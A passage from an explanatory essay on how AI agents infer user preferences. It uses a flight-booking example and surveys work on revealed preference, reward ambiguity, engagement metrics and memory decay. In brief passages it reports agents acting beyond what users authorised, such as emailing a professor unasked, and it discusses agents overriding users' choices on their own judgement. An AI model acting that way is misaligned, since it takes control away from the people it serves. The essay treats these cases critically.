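P(c | R, C) = exp(βR(c)) / Σ<sub>c′ in C</sub> exp(βR(c′)).

Here C is the *choice set* (the options the person could have chosen), R(c) is how much the person wants option c, and β is how reliably they pick what they want most. When β is 0, they choose at random.

Suppose a traveller choosing between two flights picks the preferred one 95% of the time. An agent that assumes both flights were available will treat each one-stop booking as 19 times as likely (0.95 / 0.05) from someone who prefers that flight as from someone who prefers the nonstop. For seven bookings, the ratio is 19<sup>7</sup>, or about 894 million to one. If the model includes the €100 limit, the one-stop is the only flight in the choice set, and the formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever the traveller prefers.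 The ratio is then 1, which shows that the apparent evidence of a preference came entirely from the assumption that the traveller could have booked either flight.

Freedman and colleagues tested several types of this error in simulations where a robot learned to cross small grids containing lava. The median loss was zero for every type, because the robot's beliefs often didn't shift far enough to change its route. The worst type produced losses about ten times larger than the largest under two similar types. In this type, the robot wrongly thought the person's best option was available, and didn't know about some options the person did have. The traveller's case already meets the first condition, and would meet the second if the traveller had also been comparing the flights with a train.

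The researchers also proved that some errors cancel out on average, provided the person would have chosen the same thing from either set of options. This result doesn't help with a budget limit, because the limit can change what the traveller buys.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right answer

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an agent needs further assumptions to infer a person's preferences from their choices, however long the record and even if the agent chooses the simplest explanation that fits. The paper starts by assuming that the observer knows the person's entire *policy*, π, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation. This is far more information than any inbox contains, and it lets the observer predict everything the person will do, so further watching would add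 nothing.

The observer wants to explain the policy, π, by splitting it into two parts. The first is a *reward function*, R, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The second is a *planner*, p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. A pair fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. The observer sees only π, like someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 12 but not which two.

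The first result is that any reward function at all fits any behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann then describe three very simple pairs that fit. Applied to the traveller, they are:

| What the traveller wants | How the traveller chooses |
|---|---|
| Whatever they in fact do, which scores 1, while everything else scores 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
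| Anything except what they do, which scores −1, while everything else scores 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Nothing, since every action scores 0 | Follows the same policy regardless |

Three travellers book the same seven flights and would behave identically in every future situation. The first is perfectly rational, the second is perfectly anti-rational (always choosing what they want least), and the third has no preferences. But to help the second traveller, an agent would have to buy almost anything except what that traveller would have bought.

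Nobody would seriously propose the second explanation, and the obvious reason is that it seems contrived. Scientists often deal with such cases using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their argument has three steps:

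1. Any pair that fits contains everything needed to produce π, since one only has to run the planner on the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of π plus a few short instructions, such as "score 1 for whatever π does". So all three are about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner takes only a short instruction and leaves the behaviour unchanged. So the true explanation, whatever it is, has a mirror image with the opposite preferences and about the same complexity.

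We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who pursues a goal from one who pursues the opposite goal and gets everything wrong. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, in which those instructions are short, because someone could always design a language that makes the right answer the shortest. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

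The paper also makes the stronger conjecture that a realistic account of a person is *more* complex than the silly ones, so Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. It argues that a realistic planner has to include a huge amount of detail about human bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change what people are willing to pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of each effect. The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because simplicity can't identify the right account even if the realistic and silly ones are equally complex.

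Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, given the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. These goals are opposites, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same call. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her behaviour would already require many assumptions about people.

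The paper's solution is to make such assumptions openly. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share some beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. The paper calls these *normative assumptions* and says they can't come from observed behaviour alone. One example is that people don't usually try to defeat their own aims.

An agent built on a language model has probably absorbed many of these assumptions, because it learned from text in which people explain one another's behaviour. The theorem shows that part of the agent's answer about what someone wants comes from these assumptions, and that no number of bookings can check that part. It doesn't show that the agent can't work out what people want. The assumptions that rule out the anti-rational traveller don't rule out the €100 limit, because it is common to want a nonstop flight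 and be unable to afford one.

### Ambiguity and error in learned preferences

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of AI that tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would determine it, and *partially identifiable* if the data can only narrow it down to a set of candidates. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well. They work out what remains ambiguous for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between two courses of action.

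Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every score in a reward function, for example, doesn't change how the flights rank. Whether an ambiguity does harm depends on how the agent will use the inferred reward function, which is why Skalse and colleagues analyse the data and its use together. The ambiguity between "money first" and "nonstop with a limit" is harmless while the limit lasts, but on the first trip after that, it leaves someone with a higher fare or a less comfortable flight.

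The other difficulty is *misspecification*, where the agent has a wrong model of how people turn wants into actions. For instance, most methods assume that people are neutral about risk, when they often aren't. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect that some misspecification will always remain, except perhaps in very narrow areas, because a complete model would require solving many of the main problems of psychology.

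Suppose the traveller pays €30 extra for a ticket they can change, which would save €150 if their plans changed. They think there is a 10% chance of that, so the expected saving is €15. A cautious person might still pay the €30. An agent that assumes the traveller is neutral about risk has to explain the purchase differently, perhaps by concluding that their plans change on at least one trip in five. It might then start buying changeable tickets for trips that are certain to go ahead, or stop suggesting hotels that don't give refunds.

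The practical question is whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong answer or a very wrong one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors each of the standard models can tolerate, and Skalse and Abate extend that analysis. They also cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors and better models led to smaller ones. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, even if nobody can perfect it.

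### Describing the options as the user saw them

Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) accepts that the theory has to mention beliefs, but only to describe the options a person was choosing between. On this view, preferences themselves can still be patterns in what people choose. The traveller who thought the nonstop to Rome didn't run on Tuesdays never chose against it, because it wasn't among the options as the traveller understood them.

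This repair seems good, and it also deals with the budget limit. Someone who could afford only one flight didn't choose between flights, so under the theory, the agent correctly infers nothing about their preference on stops. But the repair doesn't help the agent in practice, because the agent would need to know which flights the traveller thought they could buy, and the confirmation emails don't include that information.

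An observer must also decide how finely to describe the options. The dinner guest's choices make sense once "the last apple" is a separate option, but the day of the week the apple was picked surely doesn't need to be included. The natural test is whether a detail would change what the person chooses. It's hard to see why it would unless the person cared about it, so an observer who applies the test is already relying on some idea of the person's preferences.

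Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, concludes that modern versions of the theory escape part of Sen's criticism, which still has force outside consumer choice and markets. Of the tasks an agent performs, buying a plane ticket is about as close as any to the choices the theory handles best. But agents now on sale also read messages and calendars, and deciding whether to answer a sister's email is much less like a consumer choice.

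### Stronger assumptions about how people choose

Another reply is that the agent can learn more if it assumes more, sometimes even when it assumes that people make mistakes. In an example from *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, a person sees a coin land heads six times in a row, then chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, they choose the reverse. An observer who knows about the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, can infer that the person prefers blueberries, because they attach blueberries to whichever result they expect. If the observer instead thinks the person enjoys betting on a change, they can't infer which berry the person prefers.

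Both observers see the same choices, but those choices are evidence of preferences only when combined with an assumption about the person's mistake. Assuming the gambler's fallacy isn't arbitrary, because it also explains how people behave in other situations, where an observer can check it.

Assuming more rationality doesn't help with the flights, though. Even if the traveller is perfectly informed and never makes an error, the seven bookings fit both hypotheses, because both describe a rational person. To choose between them, the agent would need an assumption about the traveller's circumstances, such as how common tight travel budgets are among people of that age and income. That assumption may well be reasonable, but the agent would be relying on facts about other people, so it shouldn't present the result as something it learned from this traveller's own bookings.

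### Choices under different prices and limits

A better reply is to look for choices the traveller made under other conditions. Suppose the agent finds one more trip, on which the one-stop flight cost €70 and the nonstop €95, both under the limit. A money-first traveller would have taken the one-stop, and a traveller who would pay €60 extra for a nonstop would have taken the nonstop. If people pick the flight they prefer 95% of the time, this one booking favours one type of traveller over the other by a likelihood ratio of 19.

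An agent that started at 60% for "money first" has odds of 1.5 to 1. If the traveller took the one-stop flight, the odds rise to 1.5 × 19 = 28.5 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. If the traveller took the nonstop, the odds fall to 1.5 / 19 ≈ 0.08 to 1, or about 7%. The seven other bookings together do not change the probability.

Even this booking might not be enough to decide which Lisbon flight to book. Someone who takes a nonstop for an extra €25 would pay at least €25 to avoid a stop, but the nonstop to Lisbon costs €60 more. A traveller who would pay at most €40 fits neither hypothesis and should fly with a stop. Choices made at different price gaps narrow the estimate of what the traveller would pay, and they help most when those gaps are close to the one the agent now faces.

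This approach has theoretical support. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that an observer can reduce the ambiguity in a reward function by combining behaviour from several environments. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this can work for people who choose optimally, but it doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity they describe, since their anti-rational traveller would make the same choices as the rational one at every price. Once ordinary assumptions rule out that traveller, varied prices are probably the best evidence in a purchase record.

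The agent may also have evidence other than purchases. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, argue that economists should allow models that use more information than the available options and the person's choice, and that don't always conclude that the person preferred what they chose. Search history could supply such information. If the traveller had repeatedly ticked "nonstop only", looked at the prices and then unticked it, that would fit a traveller with a limit much better than one who doesn't mind stops.

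### Whether prediction is enough

For some purposes, none of this matters as long as the agent predicts well. Skalse and Abate note that when a system only has to imitate someone, the preferences it infers don't have to match the person's real ones. An airline that wants to know how many people will buy its one-stop tickets next month doesn't need to know why they buy them.

The traveller's agent has a different job, and it may have options that the traveller never had. Suppose it also finds a €60 flight to Lisbon with two stops and a night in an airport. On the seven earlier trips there was no two-stop flight cheaper than the one the traveller took. Three rules now fit the record perfectly:

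| Rule | Past bookings predicted | Choice for Lisbon with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Take the cheapest flight | 7 of 7 | Two stops, €60 |
| Take the cheapest flight with at most one stop | 7 of 7 | One stop, €90 |
| Take a nonstop if the limit allows, otherwise the cheapest flight | 7 of 7 | Nonstop, €150 |

All three rules fit the past bookings perfectly, and they would predict the same choice for the next trip if it resembled the last seven. For Lisbon, each predicts a different choice, and no past booking shows which is right. The problem is likely to get worse as agents improve at searching, because they will find more combinations of flights, trains and airports that the user never considered.

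A defender could answer that the agent should instead predict what the traveller would choose if they saw these three flights and had no limit. That is a much better target, since an agent that predicted this correctly would usually buy the right ticket. But nobody has made that choice. To predict it from the record, the agent has to decide which features of the past carry over, and that requires a view about why the traveller booked as they did. So the agent has to infer preferences again as soon as the options or the limits change.

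Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies after that step. Their observer already knows what the person would choose from any set of flights under any limit, but can't tell from this alone whether the choice would serve the person's aims or work against them. For most plane tickets, it is sensible to assume the choice would serve those aims. The assumption is weaker for choices that people often make and later regret.

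## Separating what users do from what they want on reflection

A person can choose something freely and still not want it. Suppose you are at a party and absent-mindedly eat a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that you love chips and refills the bowl. The host may be right, or you may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. In that case, the refill makes matters worse, even though the host saw everything you did and wanted only to please you, because the host assumed you wanted what you ate. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to explain why many people regret the time they spend on online platforms.

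The same group's conference poster also describes shoppers who want ice cream but think they should buy vegetables, and viewers who want action films but think they should watch documentaries. The traveller's bookings could be similar, because the €60 saving is on the screen when they book, while the three hours in a transfer lounge are weeks away.

### A model of use and benefit

The paper's model describes a person going through a stream of posts or videos one at a time. Two systems share control of the person's decisions. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. *System 2* is reflective, looks ahead and compares staying with whatever else the person could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. The model has four variables:

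- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. The paper calls this "moreishness".

If an item appeals to system 1, the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to continue, and the person leaves once system 2 has lost interest. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, knowing that system 1 may keep the person there too long.

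System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the person gains v − W from each. System 1 then holds them for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring no value and cost W each. So, on average,

utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the utility would be negative, the person doesn't visit and both quantities are 0. Here are some results for v = 3 and W = 1:

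| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Moreish to the limit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Beyond the limit | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only use cannot tell content that stays interesting for longer from content that is more moreish, because both lengthen visits from two items to five. But the first change makes the person much better off, while the second makes them worse off. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish because use keeps rising, the visits eventually become worth nothing to the person, who then abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

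Use can also rise while welfare falls even when nobody acts impulsively. Suppose a platform replaces short instructional videos with padded ones, so v falls from 3 to 1.5 and q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, with p still at 0. People now watch five videos instead of two, but their utility falls from 4 to 2.5. The paper proves that when the most-used content is worse for people than the best available content, it is either more moreish or holds their interest for longer with less value per item.

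Moreishness isn't always bad, since tempting content can also be more enjoyable. A sensible host would keep refilling the salad but still put out some chips.

### Telling good use from bad

The platform in the model can't solve this problem by measuring visits more precisely, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other observations, the most direct of which is to ask people how satisfied they were and compare their answers with the length of their visits. In the model, visits of three items have the highest average utility for the more moreish content in the table, at about 2.2. Visits of ten items average about −1.5, so the person would have been better off doing something else. Satisfaction that rises with length and then falls suggests that the content is both valuable and moreish.

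A platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay. For the same content, people want two items on average but consume five, and all three extra items are due to system 1.

Some behaviour is informative too:

- Visits get longer, but fewer people come.
- Many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break.
- More people turn on break reminders as the platform increases use.
- Automatic play raises the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos.

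An agent that works for one person can look for similar signs, such as returned purchases, a spending limit they set, or an app they have deleted three times. If the traveller sent a friend an angry message from the airport on four of the seven trips, those messages are evidence about the layovers that is missing from the bookings. They don't prove that the traveller would pay €60 to avoid a stop, because people also complain about things they would choose again.

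### Experiments on social media feeds

Most experiments on this subject concern social media feeds rather than agents. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe a common weakness of such systems, which is that they predict clicks in the hope of identifying preferences.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first, based on predicted engagement such as replies and retweets, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

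They rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political ones. The algorithm's tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so the extra use brought little extra satisfaction overall.

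Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by that user's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for may not be good for public debate. The study also covers only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

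#### Quick and careful choices

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether quick choices are a worse guide to preferences than careful ones. They asked 981 Americans to pick four films from a list. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose name the researchers assigned at random to suggest a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a fast countdown clock, while others had fifteen minutes and a slow one.

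The hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for the unhurried participants. The researchers then trained a ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the algorithm trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

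A second experiment, with 753 white men, weakens the case. Own-group preference was 0.5 points among hurried participants and 0.8 among unhurried ones, neither statistically significant. The algorithms trained on these choices still differed in the expected direction, at 3.3 places for the hurried group and 1.9 for the unhurried group. Agan (2025) has since registered further online experiments.

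Agan and colleagues also had 662 American Facebook users rate posts in their News Feed, which people tend to scroll through without much thought. Among posts that a user rated equally, Facebook ranked those from friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. For 436 of these users, the researchers also checked Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, and found no such difference. They found a similar pattern among 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. The two Facebook systems differ in other ways too, so how much thought people give to each may not fully explain the results.

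Even so, the idea is useful for an agent, which could give more weight to a flight the traveller booked after three evenings of comparing fares than to one booked in ninety seconds on a phone. Agan and colleagues propose something similar for platforms, which could survey users about how automatic each kind of behaviour is and correct for it. A platform might find, for example, that hovering over a post is more automatic than sharing it.

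#### Later studies

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave participants aged 18 to 24 a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. One said that liking a single conspiracy post had led to many more in their feed. The study can't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers left out four people who had none.

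*RLHS* (2025) concerns chatbots that advise shoppers. Participants rated the advice straight after deciding whether to buy, then rated it again after learning more about how the decision would turn out, when buyers could also return the item. A model trained on immediate ratings scored slightly higher in the first ratings, but a model trained on simulated hindsight scored higher in the later ones. A thumbs-up straight after a purchase is therefore weak evidence that the agent bought the right thing.

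Users can try to retrain a system that has learned from their impulses, but it takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a listener who wants calm music while working, on a service that benefits from longer listening. Suppose lively music keeps the listener there for ten songs and calm music for four. Even if they always accept calm music, they must accept lively music less than 40% of the time (4/10) before the service does better by playing calm music. So they have to keep refusing music they are tempted to play.

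### When the system acts

*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) points out that agents now book restaurants and buy outfits instead of suggesting them. This can protect people from their impulses, since someone whose agent orders the groceries doesn't walk past the ice cream. But if the agent learned the shopping list from impulsive purchases, it will keep buying ice cream without the moments when the person might have reconsidered.

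Undoing a bad purchase can cost more than it is worth. Suppose the agent buys the non-refundable €90 one-stop ticket to Lisbon, and the traveller would have paid up to €100 extra to fly nonstop. The nonstop ticket cost €150, only €60 more, so it was the better choice by €40. Switching now would mean paying the full €150 on top of the first ticket, so it makes sense to keep the one-stop. The mistake has cost the traveller the equivalent of €40, but the record doesn't show this loss.

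In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their values. In about 50 instances, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately, with some writing "It wasn't me". Those users still had to send the messages themselves, a step that an agent with access to an email account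 can skip.

People can also object to an action whose result they like. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Students trusted the agent least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but didn't produce the same reaction. Even after tasks they rated as successful, students reported what the researchers call "delegation regret", the feeling that an agent did more than they would have authorized. The sample was small, and because the email was the only task in which the agent contacted another person, the study can't separate the effect of an action being irreversible from that of it being visible to others.

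Some people also want to keep part of the task for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people treat how much work an AI should do and who should make the important decisions as separate questions, and that they value taking part in some activities. A traveller who enjoys choosing flights may resent an agent that does it for them, even if it chooses perfectly.

### The case for trusting behaviour

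None of this proves that agents should prefer what people say to what they do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two directly. It begins with a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have avoided the layover but never thought to rule it out. In this case the request misled the agent, and past bookings might have shown that the traveller avoids long layovers.

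In their experiment, 267 people each chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Later they made 13 similar choices themselves. An agent given only a person's earlier choices matched 74% of the later ones, while an agent given only the written instructions matched 71%. An agent given just two earlier choices did as well as the one given instructions. Choices worked better for about half the participants and instructions for about a quarter, with no difference for the rest. When participants were asked to pick one of the two agents, they did no better than chance at picking the more accurate one.

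The difficulty seems to lie in writing instructions, because instructions that an AI wrote for the same task worked about as well as the choices. But the experiment measures how well an agent predicts later choices, not whether people endorsed them. An agent that copies someone's mistakes scores well if the person repeats them. This may matter here because choices had the biggest advantage for people who often broke a standard rule of rational choice. Under that rule, someone who prefers one prize to another shouldn't switch just because the chances of winning each shrink in the same proportion. Those people may have been making errors, or may not have accepted the rule.

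#### Aspirations

Stated wishes can also be aspirations. You can tell a researcher that you want more documentaries without having to watch any, and you may say so because it sounds good. Agan and colleagues accept that people might answer to placate a surveyor, and that nobody can know someone's true preferences for certain. They think such answers are unlikely to explain their Facebook results, because participants didn't know the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked had guessed. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by having people design a feed for an invented person instead of themselves.

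A sincere aspiration can still be a bad instruction. A traveller who says "I'm going to stop taking cheap flights with awful connections" may mean it, but may also be imagining a life with more money. If the agent then books nonstop flights all year, the traveller might not be able to afford a trip they cared about. Seven past one-stop bookings are some evidence that the traveller accepts connections to save money when they are actually paying.

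#### Paternalism

Overriding someone's behaviour to serve their supposed better self can also be paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the real ones, which their results don't justify. A person who eats the chips, enjoys them and feels a little guilty may have no deeper wish to stop. The guilt might come from having had a strict parent, in which case the enjoyment might be the better guide to what they want.

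Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even if its intentions are good. They also accept that users may have rated some worrying conversations highly because they really wanted to defer to the AI, and that deferring isn't harmful in itself.

It matters a lot whether the user stated the reflective preference or the agent inferred it. If a user says "don't let me order takeaway after midnight", an agent that refuses at one in the morning is following an instruction, though the user should still be able to cancel it. If an agent notices the midnight orders and decides by itself that the user would be better off without them, it is acting on its own view of how to live. The user can't easily dispute that view, because the agent would treat every further order as another lapse. When an agent has only its own view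 to go on, it seems better for it to mention the pattern and leave the choice to the user.

#### Preferences that form when someone asks

A user may also have no reflective preference. Many people have never considered what a nonstop flight is worth to them. If an agent asks whether they would pay €60 to save three hours, they work out an answer on the spot. They might give a different answer if the agent asked whether they would accept a three-hour stop to save €60.

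*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) shows that the method of asking users what they want matters. Participants who were interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed 48% of the time, and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. For participants who filled in a structured form, the figures were 33% and 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results don't establish whether the interview uncovered wishes that the form missed or helped people develop those wishes.

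This weakens the idea that an agent could find everyone's reflective preferences by reading enough of their history, but the answers people give still have some value. A traveller who sees both fares, thinks about the layover and says "nonstop, this time" has made a decision about this trip, even if they had no view a minute earlier. An absent-minded tap on "approve" is much weaker evidence. The agent can follow the traveller's answer without settling which of the traveller's selves is the real one, but it shouldn't record a lasting preference for nonstop flights, because the answer was about one trip at one price.

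## Judging whether a past preference applies to the present request

Suppose the agent has correctly inferred that the traveller made the seven bookings, had a real choice each time and was glad to save the money. It then knows what the traveller wanted on those trips, the last of which was a year ago. It could still buy the wrong ticket to Lisbon, for either of two reasons. The preference may have lapsed, because the traveller has since had a baby and no longer wants to spend three hours in a transfer lounge to save €60. Or the preference may be unchanged but not apply to this trip, because the traveller is going to a wedding that starts two hours after landing.

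The agent needs to tell these cases apart because each calls for a different change to its memory. If it treats the wedding as a change of taste, it will overpay on the next weekend trip. If it treats the baby as a one-off exception, it will soon go back to booking connections. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a user's love of gardening should affect what the agent suggests for the weekend but not which train ticket it buys, even though the preference itself hasn't changed. Their memory system also distinguishes preferences the user has replaced from those that may still hold but that the user has asked the assistant to stop using.

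### How much a year-old booking is worth

Preferences can drift gradually, as when someone's back gets worse over several years, or change suddenly after a birth, a divorce or a new job. Even if the agent knows of no such change, it can estimate how far the passage of time should lower its confidence. The inputs here are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- At the last booking, 12 months ago, there was a 90% chance that the cheapest fare was the right one for the traveller.
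- Each month there is a 3% chance of a relevant change in the traveller's life or tastes.
- After such a change, the chance that the cheapest fare is right is 50%, so the agent has no idea either way.

The chance of getting through 12 months without a change is 0.97<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.694. The chance that the cheapest fare is right today is therefore

0.694 × 0.9 + 0.306 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78.

A year of silence has cost the agent 12 percentage points of confidence. The result depends heavily on the monthly rate, which the agent would have to guess:

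| Monthly chance of a relevant change | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 85% | 81% |
| 3% | 83% | 78% | 69% |
| 10% | 71% | 61% | 53% |

The figures fall towards 50% rather than zero because a lapsed preference is no evidence either way about what the traveller wants now. For the cheapest fare, 50% may be too high, since babies, bad backs and pay rises all push people towards nonstop tickets. If the cheapest fare were right only 30% of the time after a change, the one-year figure at the 3% rate would be 72%.

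Few studies measure how often life events change people's preferences. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again two weeks later. An event counted as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Of the 470 events, 17.5% met this threshold.

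This suggests that an agent shouldn't discard everything it knows when it hears of an event, though it doesn't give a monthly rate for flight preferences. A planned new experience is usually a smaller event than a birth or a divorce, and some of the ratings might have changed anyway. If a new job had a 17.5% chance of changing what the traveller wants from a flight, an agent that was 90% confident should drop to 83%, not 50%.

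### Four ways to handle lapsed preferences

The simplest method is to give older events less weight. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a memory system that multiplies its confidence in each stored belief by e<sup>−γt</sup>, where t is the number of days since anything last confirmed it. The rate γ is 0.01 for stable preferences, 0.1 for those tied to a project or setting, and 0.5 for passing goals, so the weights halve in about 69 days, 7 days and 1.4 days respectively. Separate rates make sense because a nut allergy should keep its weight for longer than a craving for curry.

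The researchers tuned the rates to suit simulated conversations in which at most two weeks passed between events. At these rates, even a stable belief would keep less than 3% of its weight after a year, so an agent would have almost forgotten how someone who flies once a year likes to travel. Discounting also reacts too slowly to sudden changes, because a booking from last month keeps most of its weight even if the baby arrived last week.

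A fixed expiry date is cruder. With a 12-month limit, a booking counts fully after 364 days and not at all after 366, although nothing in the calculation above changes abruptly at 12 months. Age is also a poor sign of which preferences have lapsed. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that order food and book travel, follows a simulated user who stops liking spicy food and pork but still wants restaurants rated at least 4.3 and delivery within 30 minutes. A memory that retrieved the past records most similar to the request had no way to give outdated ones less weight. It also missed the lasting rules when the request was about something else. A memory that a language model kept rewriting did better, because the model could remove the old tastes and keep the rules.

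Expiry seems more useful for claims the agent already doubts. CAPTURE sets such a claim aside so it can't affect any answer, and deletes it if nothing confirms it within 14 days.

*Change-point detection* is a family of statistical methods for finding when a pattern of behaviour changed. It needs data from after the change, so it can work well for someone who plays forty songs a day but works badly for flights. If a traveller has not flown since having a baby, the agent has to get the first trip right without any flight data from after the birth.

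These methods can also mistake two lasting preferences for a series of changes. Someone who books cheap flights for weekend trips and comfortable ones for work would seem to change their mind every few weeks. The agent should limit the old preference to the setting where it applies instead of replacing it. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, CAPTURE did this in 71% of such cases, while a memory that replaced any contradicted claim did it in 4%.

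#### Asking after a life event

An agent that learns of a life event can ask about the preferences it might affect, before the user's behaviour shows any change. To do this, the agent has to notice the event and see its connection to those preferences. HorizonBench tests whether models can. Its simulated users talk to an assistant for six months, during which an event changes several of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event but not the new preferences. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then wants direct answers. The model has to pick the response that suits her best from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

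The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of all the questions right, including those about preferences that had not changed. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if they spread their errors evenly. The overall scores are a poor guide to everyday accuracy, because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

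In a follow-up with newer models, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions, including the one about the life event. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full six months of conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. So the models often had the information about the event but didn't work out what followed from it. People usually could work it out when three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, and a majority of them picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

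Searching the history doesn't solve this. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size did. Someone who writes about a new baby rarely mentions airline connections, so a search for "flight" won't find the message.

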